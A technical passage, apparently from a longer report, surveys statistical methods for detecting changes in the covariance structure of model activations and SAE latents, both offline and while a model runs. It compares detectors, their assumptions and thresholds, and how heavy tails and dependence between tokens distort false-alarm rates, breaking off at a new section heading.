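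The method in *Divide and Conquer Dynamic Programming* reduces computation by first allowing changes only on a coarse, evenly spaced grid. A grid of 100 dates leaves about 5,000 possible segments. The method then improves each estimated date by trying every sample in a window around it. On each side, the window extends two thirds of the way to the neighbouring change (or the end of the record). If changes are far apart, the computing time grows almost in proportion to the record's length.

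Hourly sums of the features and their pairwise products would be enough to search for changes on an hourly grid, because the loss depends on the samples only through their covariance matrix. Thirty days have 720 hours and about 260,000 possible segments. With 200 features, each unpenalised fit takes on the order of 8 million operations, so the whole calculation is feasible on one computer. Locating a change more precisely than to the hour would still require the individual samples.

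### The group-fused graphical lasso

Another approach gives every sample its own precision matrix Ω_t and lets the penalties decide where the matrices differ. The group-fused graphical lasso, whose accuracy Gibberd and Roy analysed, minimises

Σ_t [tr(x_t x_tᵀ Ω_t) − ln det Ω_t] + λ₁ Σ_t Σ_{j≠k} |Ω_jk,t| + λ₂ Σ_{t≥2} ‖Ω_t − Ω_{t−1}‖,

where the Σ signs denote sums and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty with λ₁ sets many off-diagonal entries to zero, as in the ordinary graphical lasso. The penalty with λ₂ makes most consecutive matrices exactly equal, and the estimated change points are the times at which they differ.

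Using the Frobenius norm favours changes in many edges at the same time. If 100 edges each change by 0.1, the norm is √(200 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.41, because each edge appears twice in the matrix. One edge changing by 1 has the same norm. A variant that sums absolute changes would give a penalty of 20 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it is better suited to changes in a few edges.

The objective is convex, and each step of Gibberd and Roy's algorithm takes time proportional to p³T. Memory is a bigger obstacle. For 149,000 samples and 200 features, one copy of all the matrices needs at least 24 gigabytes, and the algorithm keeps several. An operator would probably have to group the samples into blocks first.

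The estimated number of changes is also unreliable. Bai and Safikhani (2022) note in *A Unified Framework for Change Point Detection in High-Dimensional Linear Models* that fused-lasso methods tend to report too many changes. One reason is that the λ₂ penalty is the same for a single jump from one matrix to another as for five smaller steps in the same direction. Gibberd and Roy's theory avoids the problem by assuming that λ₁ and λ₂ already produce the right number of changes.

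Bai and Safikhani fit one set of parameters per block of samples, drop jumps between blocks that fall below a threshold, group the rest into clusters, and search each cluster for the best change point. In an illustration with 1,000 samples, blocks of 30 and two true changes, three jumps passed the threshold and formed two clusters, which matched the true number of changes.

### Accuracy in simulations

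*Divide and Conquer Dynamic Programming* reports the most impressive results, but on an easy test. Its simulations used 400 Gaussian samples with three changes, where the covariance matrix alternated between the identity matrix and one with variances of 5 and a covariance of 0.3 between neighbouring features. Over 100 runs, the method always found three changes. The largest error in locating a change in each run averaged 0.42 samples with 10 features and 0.66 with 20.

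These changes were mostly in the variances. A covariance of 0.3 between features with variance 5 is a correlation of 0.06, so a monitor that tracked each feature's variance separately should have found the same dates. With 10 features, the divergence is about 12 nats per sample when the variances rise and 4 when they fall, compared with 0.031 when one correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

Lin and Poignard ran a more varied comparison in 2026. Each record had 200 independent Gaussian samples of 10 or 20 features, with zero, one or three changes at random dates, and each stretch had a newly drawn covariance matrix. Their own method applies a group-fused penalty to Σ instead of Ω and runs twice. The second run charges less for a jump where the first run found a large one. The table shows the average number of changes that four methods reported for 20 features whose covariances came from a few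 common factors:

| Method | No true change | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Poignard, best practical setting | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Bai and Safikhani | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Divide-and-conquer dynamic programming | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| A form of binary segmentation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lin and Poignard's method had an average location error of 3.6% of the record (about 7 samples) when there was one true change, and 22% (about 45 samples) when there were three. The error was larger with three changes partly because the measure also penalises missed changes.

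The 46 changes are hard to reconcile with the perfect counts in the earlier study. With that many changes, each segment has only about four samples, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix of 20 features, so the cause is more likely to be unsuitable settings than a flaw in the method. Lin and Poignard let cross-validation choose γ from only three values.

Their own method is just as sensitive to its settings. In a design with random sparse covariances, 20 features and three true changes, it reported an average of 36 changes with penalties chosen by one standard criterion and none with penalties chosen by another. In a third design, where only nearby features were related, it reported an average of two changes when there were none, using the setting from the table. An operator should therefore test any chosen setting on a stretch of the log believed to be stable before trusting the change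 dates it produces.

### Confidence intervals for a date

An estimated date is more useful with a margin of error, since several updates may have gone out on the same afternoon. Kaul, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Inference on the Change Point for High Dimensional Dynamic Graphical Models*, derived confidence intervals for the date of a single change. Their method linearly regresses each feature on all the others, with separate coefficients before and after the change, and chooses the date that minimises the total squared prediction error.

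The width of the interval depends on the jump size ψ, where ψ² is the sum of the squared changes in all the regression coefficients, divided by p. The error in the estimated date is of order 1/ψ² samples, so halving the jump makes the interval about four times as wide.

For small jumps, the error in the estimated date has approximately the same distribution as the position of the highest point on a random path that drifts downwards on both sides of the true date. This distribution has a known formula. For larger jumps, the path moves in discrete steps, and the operator has to simulate it to find the distribution.

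When the correlation between two features rises from 0.3 to 0.5, both regression coefficients change by 0.2, so ψ = 0.2 and 1/ψ² = 25. The small-jump formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 200 samples on either side of the estimate. A service with a million requests a day handles that many in about 17 seconds, but one with a thousand requests a day needs almost five hours.

Kaul and colleagues prove that, with enough data, estimating the coefficients doesn't widen the interval. The proof requires

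s × (ln max(p, T))^1.5 / (ψ√m)

to be small, where s is the largest number of neighbours of any feature and m is the number of samples between the change and the nearer end of the record. With 200 features, five neighbours and a change in the middle of 149,000 samples, the expression is about 0.75/ψ. That is 3.8 for ψ = 0.2, so even this large record may be too short for the theory to apply.

The theory allows mild departures from normality, including some mixtures of normal distributions, but assumes independent samples. Related requests from the same conversation would make the true interval wider. The calculation also assumes that a change occurred, so it produces an interval even when the record contains no change.

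### How long each segment must be

Fitting an unrestricted precision matrix to 50 features requires estimating 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 values per segment. In practice, each segment needs far more than the 50 samples required to invert its sample covariance matrix, because adding a second precision matrix improves the fit even when nothing has changed. For a split at a fixed date in a long record, the log-likelihood rises by about half a nat per extra value, or about 640 nats in total, and it rises further if the date is chosen to give the best fit.

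The Bayesian information criterion guards against this by requiring a gain of ½ ln T for each extra value. Suppose that only one pair of the 50 features changes, from a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5, halfway through the record. The expected gain is 0.0083 nats per sample. The record must then have about this many samples for the gain to exceed the requirement:

| What the second matrix adds | Extra values | Samples in the whole record |
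|---|---|---|
| An unrestricted matrix | 1,275 | 1,060,000 |
| A sparse matrix with 100 edges | 150 | 104,000 |
| One changed entry, if the operator knows which | 1 | 350 |

Sparsity thus reduces the minimum segment from about 530,000 samples to 52,000. Assuming the change itself is sparse could reduce it much further, although the test must then account for searching 1,225 pairs. Detecting larger changes takes fewer samples in every row.

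Published theory gives little practical help in locating changes. For its refined dates, *Divide and Conquer Dynamic Programming* requires the shortest segment's length times the squared Frobenius norm of the change in Ω to exceed p⁴(ln n)², where p is the number of features and n is the length of the record. In the paper's own simulation with 20 features, that product is around 1,300 and the threshold is about 5.7 million, yet the method dated the changes almost perfectly.

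### Gradual drift

All these methods assume constant stretches separated by jumps, so they approximate a slow drift by a series of steps. Suppose a correlation rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5 over 100,000 samples, and binary segmentation accepts any split that gains more than 10 nats. The first split, near the middle, gains about 200 nats. Splitting the two halves gains about 23 and 30. The next splits would gain less than 5 each, so the search stops with three false change points. More data makes this error worse: if the same drift spans a million samples, the search returns seven.

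The steps in a staircase all go in the same direction, and their number grows when the operator lowers the threshold or adds data. Plotting the correlation for each day, instead of each estimated segment, shows whether it really jumps. A staged release can also look like a drift, as when the share of misrouted requests at Anthropic grew over several weeks, so a drift may still have a cause worth finding.

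*Multiple Change Point Detection in the Mean and Covariance* (Cen and Cho, 2026) presents a method that allows the means to vary smoothly as well as jump, and detects jumps in the means separately from changes in the covariance. Separate detection helps because a large shift in the means can hide a change in covariance from tests that look for both at once. The method still requires the covariance to change abruptly, so a slow drift in how features co-vary would remain a problem.

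### Daily and weekly cycles

Traffic cycles produce changes that are real but usually uninteresting. In the earlier example with two topics, the correlation between two features was 0.50 when the topics were evenly mixed and 0.26 when the mix was 90/10. If the first mix is typical of the day and the second of the night, a week's log contains about 14 changes in covariance without any change to the model, and a model update on Wednesday afternoon would add one more.

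One remedy is to compare each hour of the week only with the same hour in other weeks, running a separate search for each of the 168 hours. At a million requests a day, an average hour has about 42,000 requests, which is plenty for 200 features. A lasting change in the model should appear in most of the searches in the same week, while the normal difference between day and night appears in none. The operator can then compare the same hours on consecutive days within that week to narrow down the date. A fault lasting only a few hours is easy to miss, because it affects a single week's data in only a few of the searches.

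Stored runs of a fixed prompt set avoid cycles in user traffic, but they can help locate a change only if someone scheduled them before it happened. If the log contains only live traffic, a change that appears on the same date across many hours could still come from a lasting shift in what users ask. The two-by-two comparison can check for this.

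## Raising an alarm while the model is running

Soon after a change, a live monitor has too few new samples to estimate the new Ω. Keshavarz and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating only the old Ω and checking whether it predicts each feature from the others as accurately as it did in the reference period. Other papers offer detectors for different kinds of change. Nearly all tests of these detectors use simulated data or share prices.

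### The prediction-error test

Ω contains the best linear prediction of every feature. If x is a sample with the reference mean subtracted, entry s of the vector Ωx, divided by Ω_ss, is the error in predicting feature s from all the others. Without a change, this error has variance 1/Ω_ss. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Estimate Ω from the reference period, using CLIME or graphical lasso software.
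2. Compute Ωx for each of the latest w samples.
3. For each feature, average the squared prediction error over this window and divide by its normal variance. The result, Y_s, averages one if nothing has changed.
4. Apply the function f(Y) = Y − 1 − ln Y to each feature's value.
5. Add up the p results, subtract the total expected without a change, and divide by its standard deviation. This gives a score.
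6. Flag a change if the score exceeds a quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 2.33 for a false-alarm probability of 1% per window.
7. If there is no flag, re-estimate Ω after every batch of new samples, using all the data since the last change. If there is one, collect a new reference period and start again.

As a formula, step 3 is

Y_s = (1 / (w Ω_ss)) Σ_r [(Ωx_r)_s]²,

where Σ_r denotes a sum over the samples in the window. The function f is zero when Y = 1 and positive on both sides, so a feature that becomes easier to predict can't cancel one that becomes harder. Its values are 0.018 at Y = 1.2, 0.023 at 0.8 and 0.31 at 2.

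Step 5 needs no simulation because, for Gaussian data, w × Y_s has a chi-square distribution with w degrees of freedom. This gives f(Y_s) a mean of about 1/w and a standard deviation of about √2/w. For w = 50, the exact values are 0.0201 and 0.0285. The correlation between two features' values of f is roughly the fourth power of their partial correlation, so a partial correlation of 0.3 produces a correlation of only 0.008. With 200 features and few strong edges, the total therefore averages about 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.40, and the monitor flags a window when the total exceeds about 5.0.

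In the A–B–C chain, suppose the A–B correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The old Ω still predicts A as 0.6B, so the error variance rises from 0.64 to 1. Y then averages 1.56 for A and 1.41 for B, and stays at 1 for C. The three values of f add up to 0.18. If these were the only features, the score would rise by 3.6 on average, well past the threshold. With another 197 unaffected features, the same change raises the score by only 0.46, and the chance of flagging a given window rises from 1% to about 3%.

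The normal quantile is an approximation for large, sparse graphs. The proof requires the largest number of neighbours times the average to be small compared with √p. With five neighbours per feature, the product is 25, while √200 is about 14, so the proof does not clearly cover the example configuration. In simulations, though, the false-alarm rate stayed near 1% even for a star-shaped graph, where one feature neighbours all the others. Heavy tails are a more serious problem for the quantile and affect how an operator should set the alarm level.

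Step 7 carries two risks. If the test misses a small change, the next update mixes samples from after the change into the reference, so later windows look more normal. After a false alarm, the monitor cannot run until it has a new reference, which can take several hours. Keshavarz and colleagues reduce the second risk by requiring five flags in a row before raising an alarm. Successive windows share all but one sample, so this filters out only brief threshold crossings. An operator could instead keep the original reference fixed and leave the monitor running after an alarm while someone investigates.

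### How large a change must be

Keshavarz and colleagues prove that, for large p, the test meets a chosen false-alarm probability π₀ and miss probability π₁ if the average of f over the features, evaluated at each feature's expected Y, is at least

(4/w) √{[ln(1/(2π₀)) + ln(1/(2π₁))] / p}.

With p = 200, w = 50, π₀ = 0.01 and π₁ = 0.05, this is 0.08 × √(6.21/200), or about 0.014. If all the features change equally, their prediction-error variances must rise by about 18% or fall by about 16%. The condition is somewhat cautious, since a direct calculation for independent features gives a rise of about 14%.

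If only one feature changes, it has to supply the whole total of 200 × 0.014 = 2.8, so its prediction-error variance must rise about 5.5-fold or fall to about 2% of its old value. The required change grows with the number of features monitored. With 50 features instead of 200, a 3.7-fold rise would be enough. The paper suggests computing the score separately for groups of features and taking the largest. This would suit SAE latents that belong to one concept, but the paper doesn't work out the threshold.

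Longer windows help a great deal because the required average is inversely proportional to w. Keshavarz and colleagues recommend a window of order ln p, which is about 5 for 200 features. At w = 5, all the prediction-error variances would have to rise by 63%. But a longer window takes longer to fill. When half its samples were taken after a small change, the deviation of Y from one is half its full size, and f is only about a quarter of its full size.

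### Results in simulations

The simulations support the theory for the changes they cover. In the first set, Ω was known and the change multiplied every entry by the same factor. The false-alarm rate was close to the intended 1% throughout. The test missed about 1% of changes with 800 features and a window of only 15 samples. It did equally well when half the eigenvalues of Ω changed by 20%.

A second set used an estimated Ω, 100 features and w = 20. Each of the 50 records had 10,000 samples and three changes, and an alarm required five flags in a row:

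| Change | Median delay (samples) |
|---|---|
| Every entry of Ω rises by 20% | 51 to 54 |
| The 50 largest eigenvalues of Ω rise by 40% | 31 to 33 |
| A new random Ω | 4 |

The delays hardly varied with the length of the reference period, the size of the update batches or how often the software chose a new penalty. The first change took longest to detect because its expected score with this window is at most about 2.2, just below the threshold of 2.33. The alarm was therefore raised only when a run of samples happened to push the score above the threshold.

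Multiplying Ω by 1.2 divides every variance by 1.2 and leaves every correlation and partial correlation unchanged. The most favourable results are therefore for a change in scale, which a monitor of the features' variances would also detect. The test on real data has a similar weakness. Keshavarz and colleagues applied the method to 300 random sets of 100 companies from the S&P 500 share index, with w = 22 trading days. It flagged changes around the 2008 financial crisis, in late 2010, in September 2011 and in autumn 2014. All of these were near periods of relatively high volatility, so they don't show whether the method responded to relationships between shares or only to the size of their movements.

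### Changes that leave the prediction errors alone

The test uses only the variance of each feature's prediction error. Suppose 200 features are initially independent with variance one. The best prediction of each feature from the others is then zero, so the prediction error is the feature itself. If the features later become correlated but keep their variances, every Y still averages one, so the expected signal is zero.

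Such a change can be very large, but the score would behave almost exactly as before. If all 19,900 correlations rise from 0 to 0.1, for example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 9 nats per sample, almost 300 times that of one correlation rising from 0.3 to 0.5. If the correlations became much stronger, the score would fluctuate more and cross the threshold more often, but its average would stay the same.

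This blind spot could often matter for activations. For example, an operator who monitors principal components starts with uncorrelated features, which is the situation where the blind spot occurs. Keshavarz and colleagues acknowledge the problem but believe it rarely matters in practice.

New edges are a problem for other features too. When only the A–C correlation in the chain changes, from 0.36 to 0.5, the old Ω still predicts A and C from B alone, with the same error variance as before. Only the prediction of B gets slightly worse, with Y averaging 1.12. As a result, f sums to 0.006, compared with 0.18 for the weakened A–B link.

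### Checking every pair

*Online detection of local abrupt changes in high-dimensional Gaussian graphical models* closes this gap by using more of the same calculation. Without a change, the covariance matrix of Ωx is ΩΣΩ, which equals Ω. The test therefore averages (Ωx)(Ωx)ᵀ over the window and compares every entry with the matching entry of Ω. It divides each difference by its standard error,

√[(Ω_jj Ω_kk + Ω_jk²) / w],

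and takes the largest absolute value. The diagonal entries carry the same information as the Y values, and the off-diagonal entries show whether two features' prediction errors have started to move together in a new way.

The threshold has to allow for 20,100 separate entries. For a 1% false-alarm probability, it is about 5.0 standard errors in a long window. It rises to about 5.5 when w = 50, because averages of products have heavier tails than a normal distribution. At that higher threshold, a single feature's prediction-error variance has to rise about threefold for a 95% chance of detection, compared with 5.5-fold under the condition for the summed test.

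The proof requires a window much longer than (ln p)³, which is 149 for 200 features. It also assumes that each feature has a bounded number of neighbours and that no partial correlation approaches one. The window requirement may be stricter than necessary, because the theoretical threshold was close to the correct one in a check with 100 features and a million simulated windows of length 50.

### Comparing covariances inside the window

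*Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks* (Li and Li, 2019) describes a test that compares covariance matrices without using Ω. The test keeps the latest H samples and splits them into an older and a newer part at every possible point. For each split, it estimates the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices, multiplying only different samples together, as in Li and Chen's two-sample test. It then takes a weighted sum of these estimates and compares it with its normal variation, estimated from a training sample.

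The data don't have to be Gaussian, as long as fourth moments exist. Samples can depend on one another if the dependence ends after M steps, because the test leaves out products of samples that are M or fewer steps apart. In live traffic of a million requests a day, a user who replies after a minute sends the second message about 700 requests after the first, so a window of 100 would rarely contain both. Like Li and Chen's test, the method assumes that no eigenvalue dominates Σ.

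Because the test compares samples within the same window, the signal disappears once all H samples come from after the change. A change that passes through the window without raising an alarm may never raise one, whereas a test with a fixed reference can still detect it in later windows. However, the moving comparison is less sensitive to daily traffic cycles, because they change very little within 100 requests.

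The three tests need very different window lengths to detect the same change. The table gives the approximate length at which each test has a 50% chance of flagging the change, assuming 200 Gaussian features, a known reference distribution and a 1% false-alarm probability per window. In the second and third rows, A, B and C form the chain and the other 197 features are independent. In the other rows, all features start independent. The change occurs in the middle of the window for the test of covariances and at the start for the other two.

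| Change | Summed prediction errors | Largest entry | Covariances inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variance rises by 18% | 17 | 190 | 900 |
| A–B correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 250 | 120 | 24,000 |
| A–C correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.5 | 7,500 | 540 | 150,000 |
| All correlations rise from 0 to 0.1 | No length is enough | 100 | 15 |

The values in the last column are so high in the two middle rows partly because the test estimates the old covariance from half a window. With a long reference, the same sum of squares would need about 4,000 samples to detect the A–B change. That is still far more than the largest entry would need, because the sum adds up the noise from all 19,900 pairs.

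Most of these windows are short for a busy service. At a million requests a day, 540 samples arrive in under a minute and 7,500 in 11 minutes. Much of the literature on online detection tries to reduce the number of samples needed, but such an operator has plenty, so windows of several hundred or several thousand requests make more sense than windows of 20. The accuracy of the reference limits how long the window can be. If the reference is the plain inverse of the covariance matrix estimated from 149,000 samples, estimation error hardly affects the summed test at w = 50, but at w = 5,000 it raises the false-alarm probability from 1% to about 3.5%.

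### Searching back without a fixed window

An operator who doesn't know how large a change to expect can't know the best window length. Moen (2025), in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, tests many lengths at once. After each sample, the method considers possible change times whose distances from the present grow roughly geometrically. For each time, it compares the covariance matrix of all samples before it with that of all samples since. It measures the difference by the operator norm, which here is the largest change in variance along any direction.

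After a million samples, the method has only 38 candidate dates for the change. It reuses them, so it can store running sums instead of the whole history. The tested date's distance from the present may differ from the true date's by up to a factor of two. For tests that compare averages, this error loses at most a third of the signal. With p features, each update after t samples takes on the order of p³ ln t operations, and storage is of order p² ln t. For 200 features and 38 dates, at p³ operations per date, each request takes about 300 million operations, which is heavy but feasible at a dozen requests a second.

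The false-alarm guarantee covers the entire run, however long, and not just one window. In return, the bound on the delay is

C × max(p, ln 2τ) / ω²

samples, where τ is the number of samples before the change, ω is the operator norm of the change divided by the larger of the two matrices' norms, and C is an unknown constant. The delay can therefore grow in proportion to p even when only a few features change. For the weakened A–B link among 200 features, ω is about 0.17, and the bound is roughly 6,900 times C. Moen also proposes a version for changes in few features, with a shorter guaranteed delay.

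The theory assumes independent samples with mean zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The main simulations test changes in the mean, and the covariance example uses currency exchange rates, so the paper gives little evidence of how long the detection delay would be in practice.

### Tracking eigenvalues against a small reference

When reference data are scarce, a spectral method may be more suitable. In *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection*, Bao, Cheong and colleagues (2026) multiply the inverse of the reference covariance matrix by the covariance matrix of later samples. If both matrices were exact and nothing had changed, all the eigenvalues of this product would be 1. With limited data, the eigenvalues spread out even without a change, but random matrix theory predicts how far.

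The method adds up a function of the eigenvalues, such as ln(1 + λ), and records how much the sum changes with each new sample. It subtracts the expected change, divides by the standard deviation and adds the result to a running total. If the distribution of the data stays the same, this total behaves like a random walk. The alarm goes off when the total crosses a boundary, which is set to give a chosen probability of ever raising a false alarm.

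The method inverts the reference covariance matrix without regularisation, so the reference must contain more samples than there are features, though it doesn't need many more. The main simulations used 150 reference samples for 100 features, plus another 150 to start the second matrix. This is far fewer than the thousands of samples that the tests based on a sparse Ω need.

The delay depends on whether the features' average relative variance changes, meaning the trace of Σ₀⁻¹Σ₁ divided by the number of features p, where Σ₀ is the old covariance matrix and Σ₁ the new one. If it changes, the delay is of order ln n, where n is the number of samples before monitoring starts. If it doesn't, the delay is close to order √n, and summing the eigenvalues λ no longer works, although summing ln(1 + λ) does. The rise of all correlations from 0 to 0.1 leaves this average unchanged, so the spectral method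 can detect it, but more slowly than a general rise in variance. The theory doesn't cover changes in only a few features, because their effect on these averages vanishes as p grows.

Bao and colleagues report that when all 100 variances rose by 10%, the version with ln(1 + λ) always raised an alarm, on average 54 samples after an early change and 76 after a later one. Later changes take longer to detect because the second matrix already contains many samples from before the change. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was 6.3% for Gaussian data and 8.9% for data with somewhat heavier tails.

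The simulations labelled as changes in correlation are less informative, because they also double every variance. For early changes in Gaussian data, the delay was 5.4 samples when the covariance between neighbouring features was 0.1 and 5.6 when it was 0.9. The doubled variances evidently triggered the alarm, since a larger covariance did not shorten the delay.

The same caution applies to the paper's comparison with Li and Li's test, which used 50 features. For a 10% rise in all variances, the spectral method took 82 samples, while Li and Li's test took 402 and detected only a third of the changes. For the "correlation" changes, the spectral method's advantage shrank as the covariance grew, from 5.8 samples against 17.7 at the lowest covariance to 6.2 against 6.4 at the highest. Neither set of results isolates a change in correlation at constant variance.

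### Changes in the order of samples

*CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) monitors the relationship between successive samples, which a covariance matrix of single samples does not contain. It fits a matrix Θ that predicts each sample from the one before it, x_t ≈ Θx_{t−1}. It updates Θ with every sample and can give older samples less weight. The detector follows the largest r eigenvalues of Θ, matches each one to its previous value, and raises an alarm when they start to move together in a consistent direction.

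The paper gives an example with two features. In one process, each feature at time t is θ times its own previous value plus noise. In the other, the first feature is −θ times the second's previous value, and the second is θ times the first's previous value, again plus noise. With the same independent noise, both processes have the covariance matrix I/(1 − θ²), where I is the identity matrix. Switching from one to the other changes neither Σ nor Ω, so the other detectors would have no change in covariance to find.

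Σ can also change while Θ stays the same, and this case matters more for a monitor that records one vector per request. If successive requests are independent and centred, the best Θ is zero whatever their covariance. *CHASM* is better suited to successive tokens within one text, where order is meaningful.

Of these detectors, it has also had the test closest to real activations. Khamesi and colleagues applied it to embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network produces to represent its input, with up to 64 dimensions. They scored accuracy by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes found and ranges from 0 to 1:

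| Data | *CHASM* | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Images, CLIP embeddings | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Newsgroup posts, CLIP embeddings | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia articles by token, Qwen3 embeddings | 0.50 | 0.49 |

These are each method's best results over a range of settings, so an operator who has to choose settings in advance should expect worse performance. The changes were in the inputs, such as a new topic, while the network's weights stayed fixed. In the first two datasets, the samples between changes were independent, so their order can't explain the good results. The method probably did well because the embeddings have a nonzero mean, which would make Θ depend on the mean as well, and the mean shifts when the topic changes. None of the six competing methods was one of the covariance detectors above.

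### Comparing the detectors

| Detector | Change it suits | Main assumptions | Delay | Operations per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keshavarz and colleagues | Prediction-error variances of many features | Independent Gaussian samples; sparse, accurately estimated Ω | Up to about w for strong changes, longer for weak ones | About p², plus re-estimation |
| *Online detection of local abrupt changes in high-dimensional Gaussian graphical models* | A few entries of Ω | The same, with w much longer than (ln p)³ | Up to about w for strong changes | About p² |
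| Li and Li | Many covariances or variances | Finite fourth moments; dependence that ends after M steps; no dominant eigenvalue | Shorter for larger total squared changes; an alarm may never come once the change has left the window | About pH + H² |
| Moen | Variance along some direction | Independent samples; tails no heavier than normal | Up to order p/ω² | About p³ ln t |
| Bao and colleagues | Average relative variance, or the spread of eigenvalues | Independent samples; more reference samples than features | Order ln n, or close to √n if average relative variance is constant | About p³ |
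| Khamesi and colleagues | How each sample depends on the previous one | Finite moments; a meaningful order | No general formula | About p²r |

For the configuration with 200 latents, a sensible first version would run both the summed test and the largest-entry test. Both start from the product Ωx, which takes 40,000 multiplications per request, and each detects changes that the other detects slowly or misses. Giving each test half of the permitted false-alarm probability keeps the combined probability within the limit for any one window, but not over a whole day, when the monitor will examine a million windows.

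## Setting the alarm level

The thresholds for the live tests assume that samples are Gaussian and independent, that the reference is accurate, and that the operator runs only one test. Activations are neither Gaussian nor independent, and a live monitor soon runs many tests. These violations can make the monitor raise an alarm in almost every window even when nothing has changed.

### Heavy tails

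In the summed prediction-error test, Y_s is the average over the window of feature s's squared prediction errors, each divided by its normal variance. Suppose there are 200 weakly related features, the window holds w = 50 independent samples, and the prediction errors have a kurtosis κ of 9 instead of the normal value of 3. The average score on unchanged data follows in five steps:

1. A standardised error has a mean square of 1 and a mean fourth power of κ, so its square has variance κ − 1. That is 8, compared with 2 for normal errors.
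2. Averaging 50 squares divides the variance by 50, so Y_s has variance 0.16 instead of 0.04.
3. Near Y = 1, the function f(Y) = Y − 1 − ln Y is approximately (Y − 1)²/2. Its average is therefore about half the variance of Y, or 0.08 instead of 0.02.
4. Over 200 features, the total averages 16 instead of 4.
5. The test subtracts 4 and divides by 0.4, the standard deviation for Gaussian data. The average score is (16 − 4)/0.4 = 30.

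The score's standard deviation also rises, from 1 to about 4, so practically every window exceeds the 1% threshold of 2.33.

For p features with kurtosis κ, the average score is about (κ − 3)√(p/8). The window length cancels out, so a longer window doesn't lower the average. With 200 features, a kurtosis of only 3.47 puts the average score at the threshold, and the test then flags about half of all windows.

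This approximation overstates the problem for some distributions. The t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 9, but much of that comes from rare extreme values, and f grows more slowly than (Y − 1)²/2 when Y is large. Without the approximation, f averages about 0.054 per feature and the score averages about 17, still seven times the threshold. A kurtosis of 9 is also not extreme for SAE latents, since a latent that is zero in 95% of requests and constant in the rest has a kurtosis of 18.

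A kurtosis of 9 also affects the largest-entry test by doubling the standard deviation of the diagonal entries of Y_s, so a threshold set at 5.5 standard errors is actually at 2.75. On average, about one of the 200 diagonal entries would cross it by chance in each window. The variance of the off-diagonal entries doesn't change if the features' errors are independent, but it triples if the errors share one scale, as in the multivariate t distribution.

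Keshavarz and colleagues used the normal threshold, at a 5% rate, in their test on share prices. They acknowledge that daily prices are neither independent nor Gaussian, so they used daily log returns, which they treat as approximately Gaussian. But log returns usually have heavy tails, so some of the changes they found may be false alarms.

### Dependence between successive tokens

If every token counts as a sample, neighbouring samples partly repeat one another. The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus independent noise. With a coefficient of 0.9, values k tokens apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. For Gaussian data, their squares have a correlation of (0.9^k)² = 0.81^k. Compared with independent samples, the variance of an average of many squares is larger by a factor of

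1 + 2(0.81 + 0.81² + …) = (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 9.5.

A variance estimate from 1,000 tokens is therefore about as precise as one from 105 independent tokens. For a covariance between two unrelated features, the product of their coefficients replaces 0.81. If one coefficient is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the factor is only 1.2, so the factor is largest for pairs in which both features change slowly.

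In a window of 50 tokens, the factor is slightly smaller, about 8.6. The same approximation then gives an average score of about 76 for the summed test, even if every feature is perfectly Gaussian.

### Measurements in language models

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured dependence between tokens in five language models. For 500 texts, they subtracted the average activation vector at each position, then compared the vector at the last token with the vector a given number of tokens earlier. The correlation disappeared within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, while in the deepest layers it fell to a plateau that extended across the whole text.

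The plateau reflects something that all tokens in a text share, such as its topic. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens within each text, the plateau remained but the decay with distance vanished. When they subtracted each text's mean activation, the plateau disappeared.

A first-order autoregression can describe the decay in correlation but not the plateau, so it overstates the effective sample size of long texts. Suppose the correlation between any two tokens of a text levels off at 0.3, so that their squares have a correlation of 0.09. The variance factor for n tokens is then at least 1 + 0.09(n − 1), which keeps growing with n. A text of 1,000 tokens is worth at most 11 independent samples, and so is a text of 10,000 tokens. Under the autoregression, the longer text would count as about 1,050. The 0.3 is only illustrative, but any plateau limits how many independent samples a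 text is worth.

SAE latents differ greatly in how long they stay active. In Gemma 2 2B, Cagnetta and Acevedo took the 1,000 most active latents in each layer and counted how many tokens in a row each stayed active. The average rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network, and a few latents stayed active for tens of tokens. With the tokens shuffled, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3.

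Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to fitting the autoregression itself. Their SAE gives each latent j a state h_j that carries over from one token to the next:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t),

where a_j(t) is the latent's new activation at token t and training chooses λ_j, up to a limit of 0.999. Most latents learned a small λ and a few learned a very large one. If λ were an autoregressive coefficient, the variance factor would be 1.7 at λ = 0.5 and about 1,000 at λ = 0.999. The comparison is loose, because the new activations are not independent noise and λ also depends on what helps the SAE reconstruct the model's activations. Still, it suggests that no single coefficient suits all 200 latents, and that 0.9 is too high for most of them.

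The dependence also changes within a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that the correlation at a given distance differs between early and late positions, and that the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of that would occur without any dependence, since 500 random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would account for 25%, but the rest is real dependence.

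The autoregression therefore shows how large the error can be, but an operator shouldn't use it to correct a threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring the distribution of each observation given the past ones. For tokens, this could mean predicting each feature from earlier tokens and monitoring the prediction errors. The configuration with 200 latents avoids most of the problem more simply by recording one vector per request.

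### Requests from the same conversation

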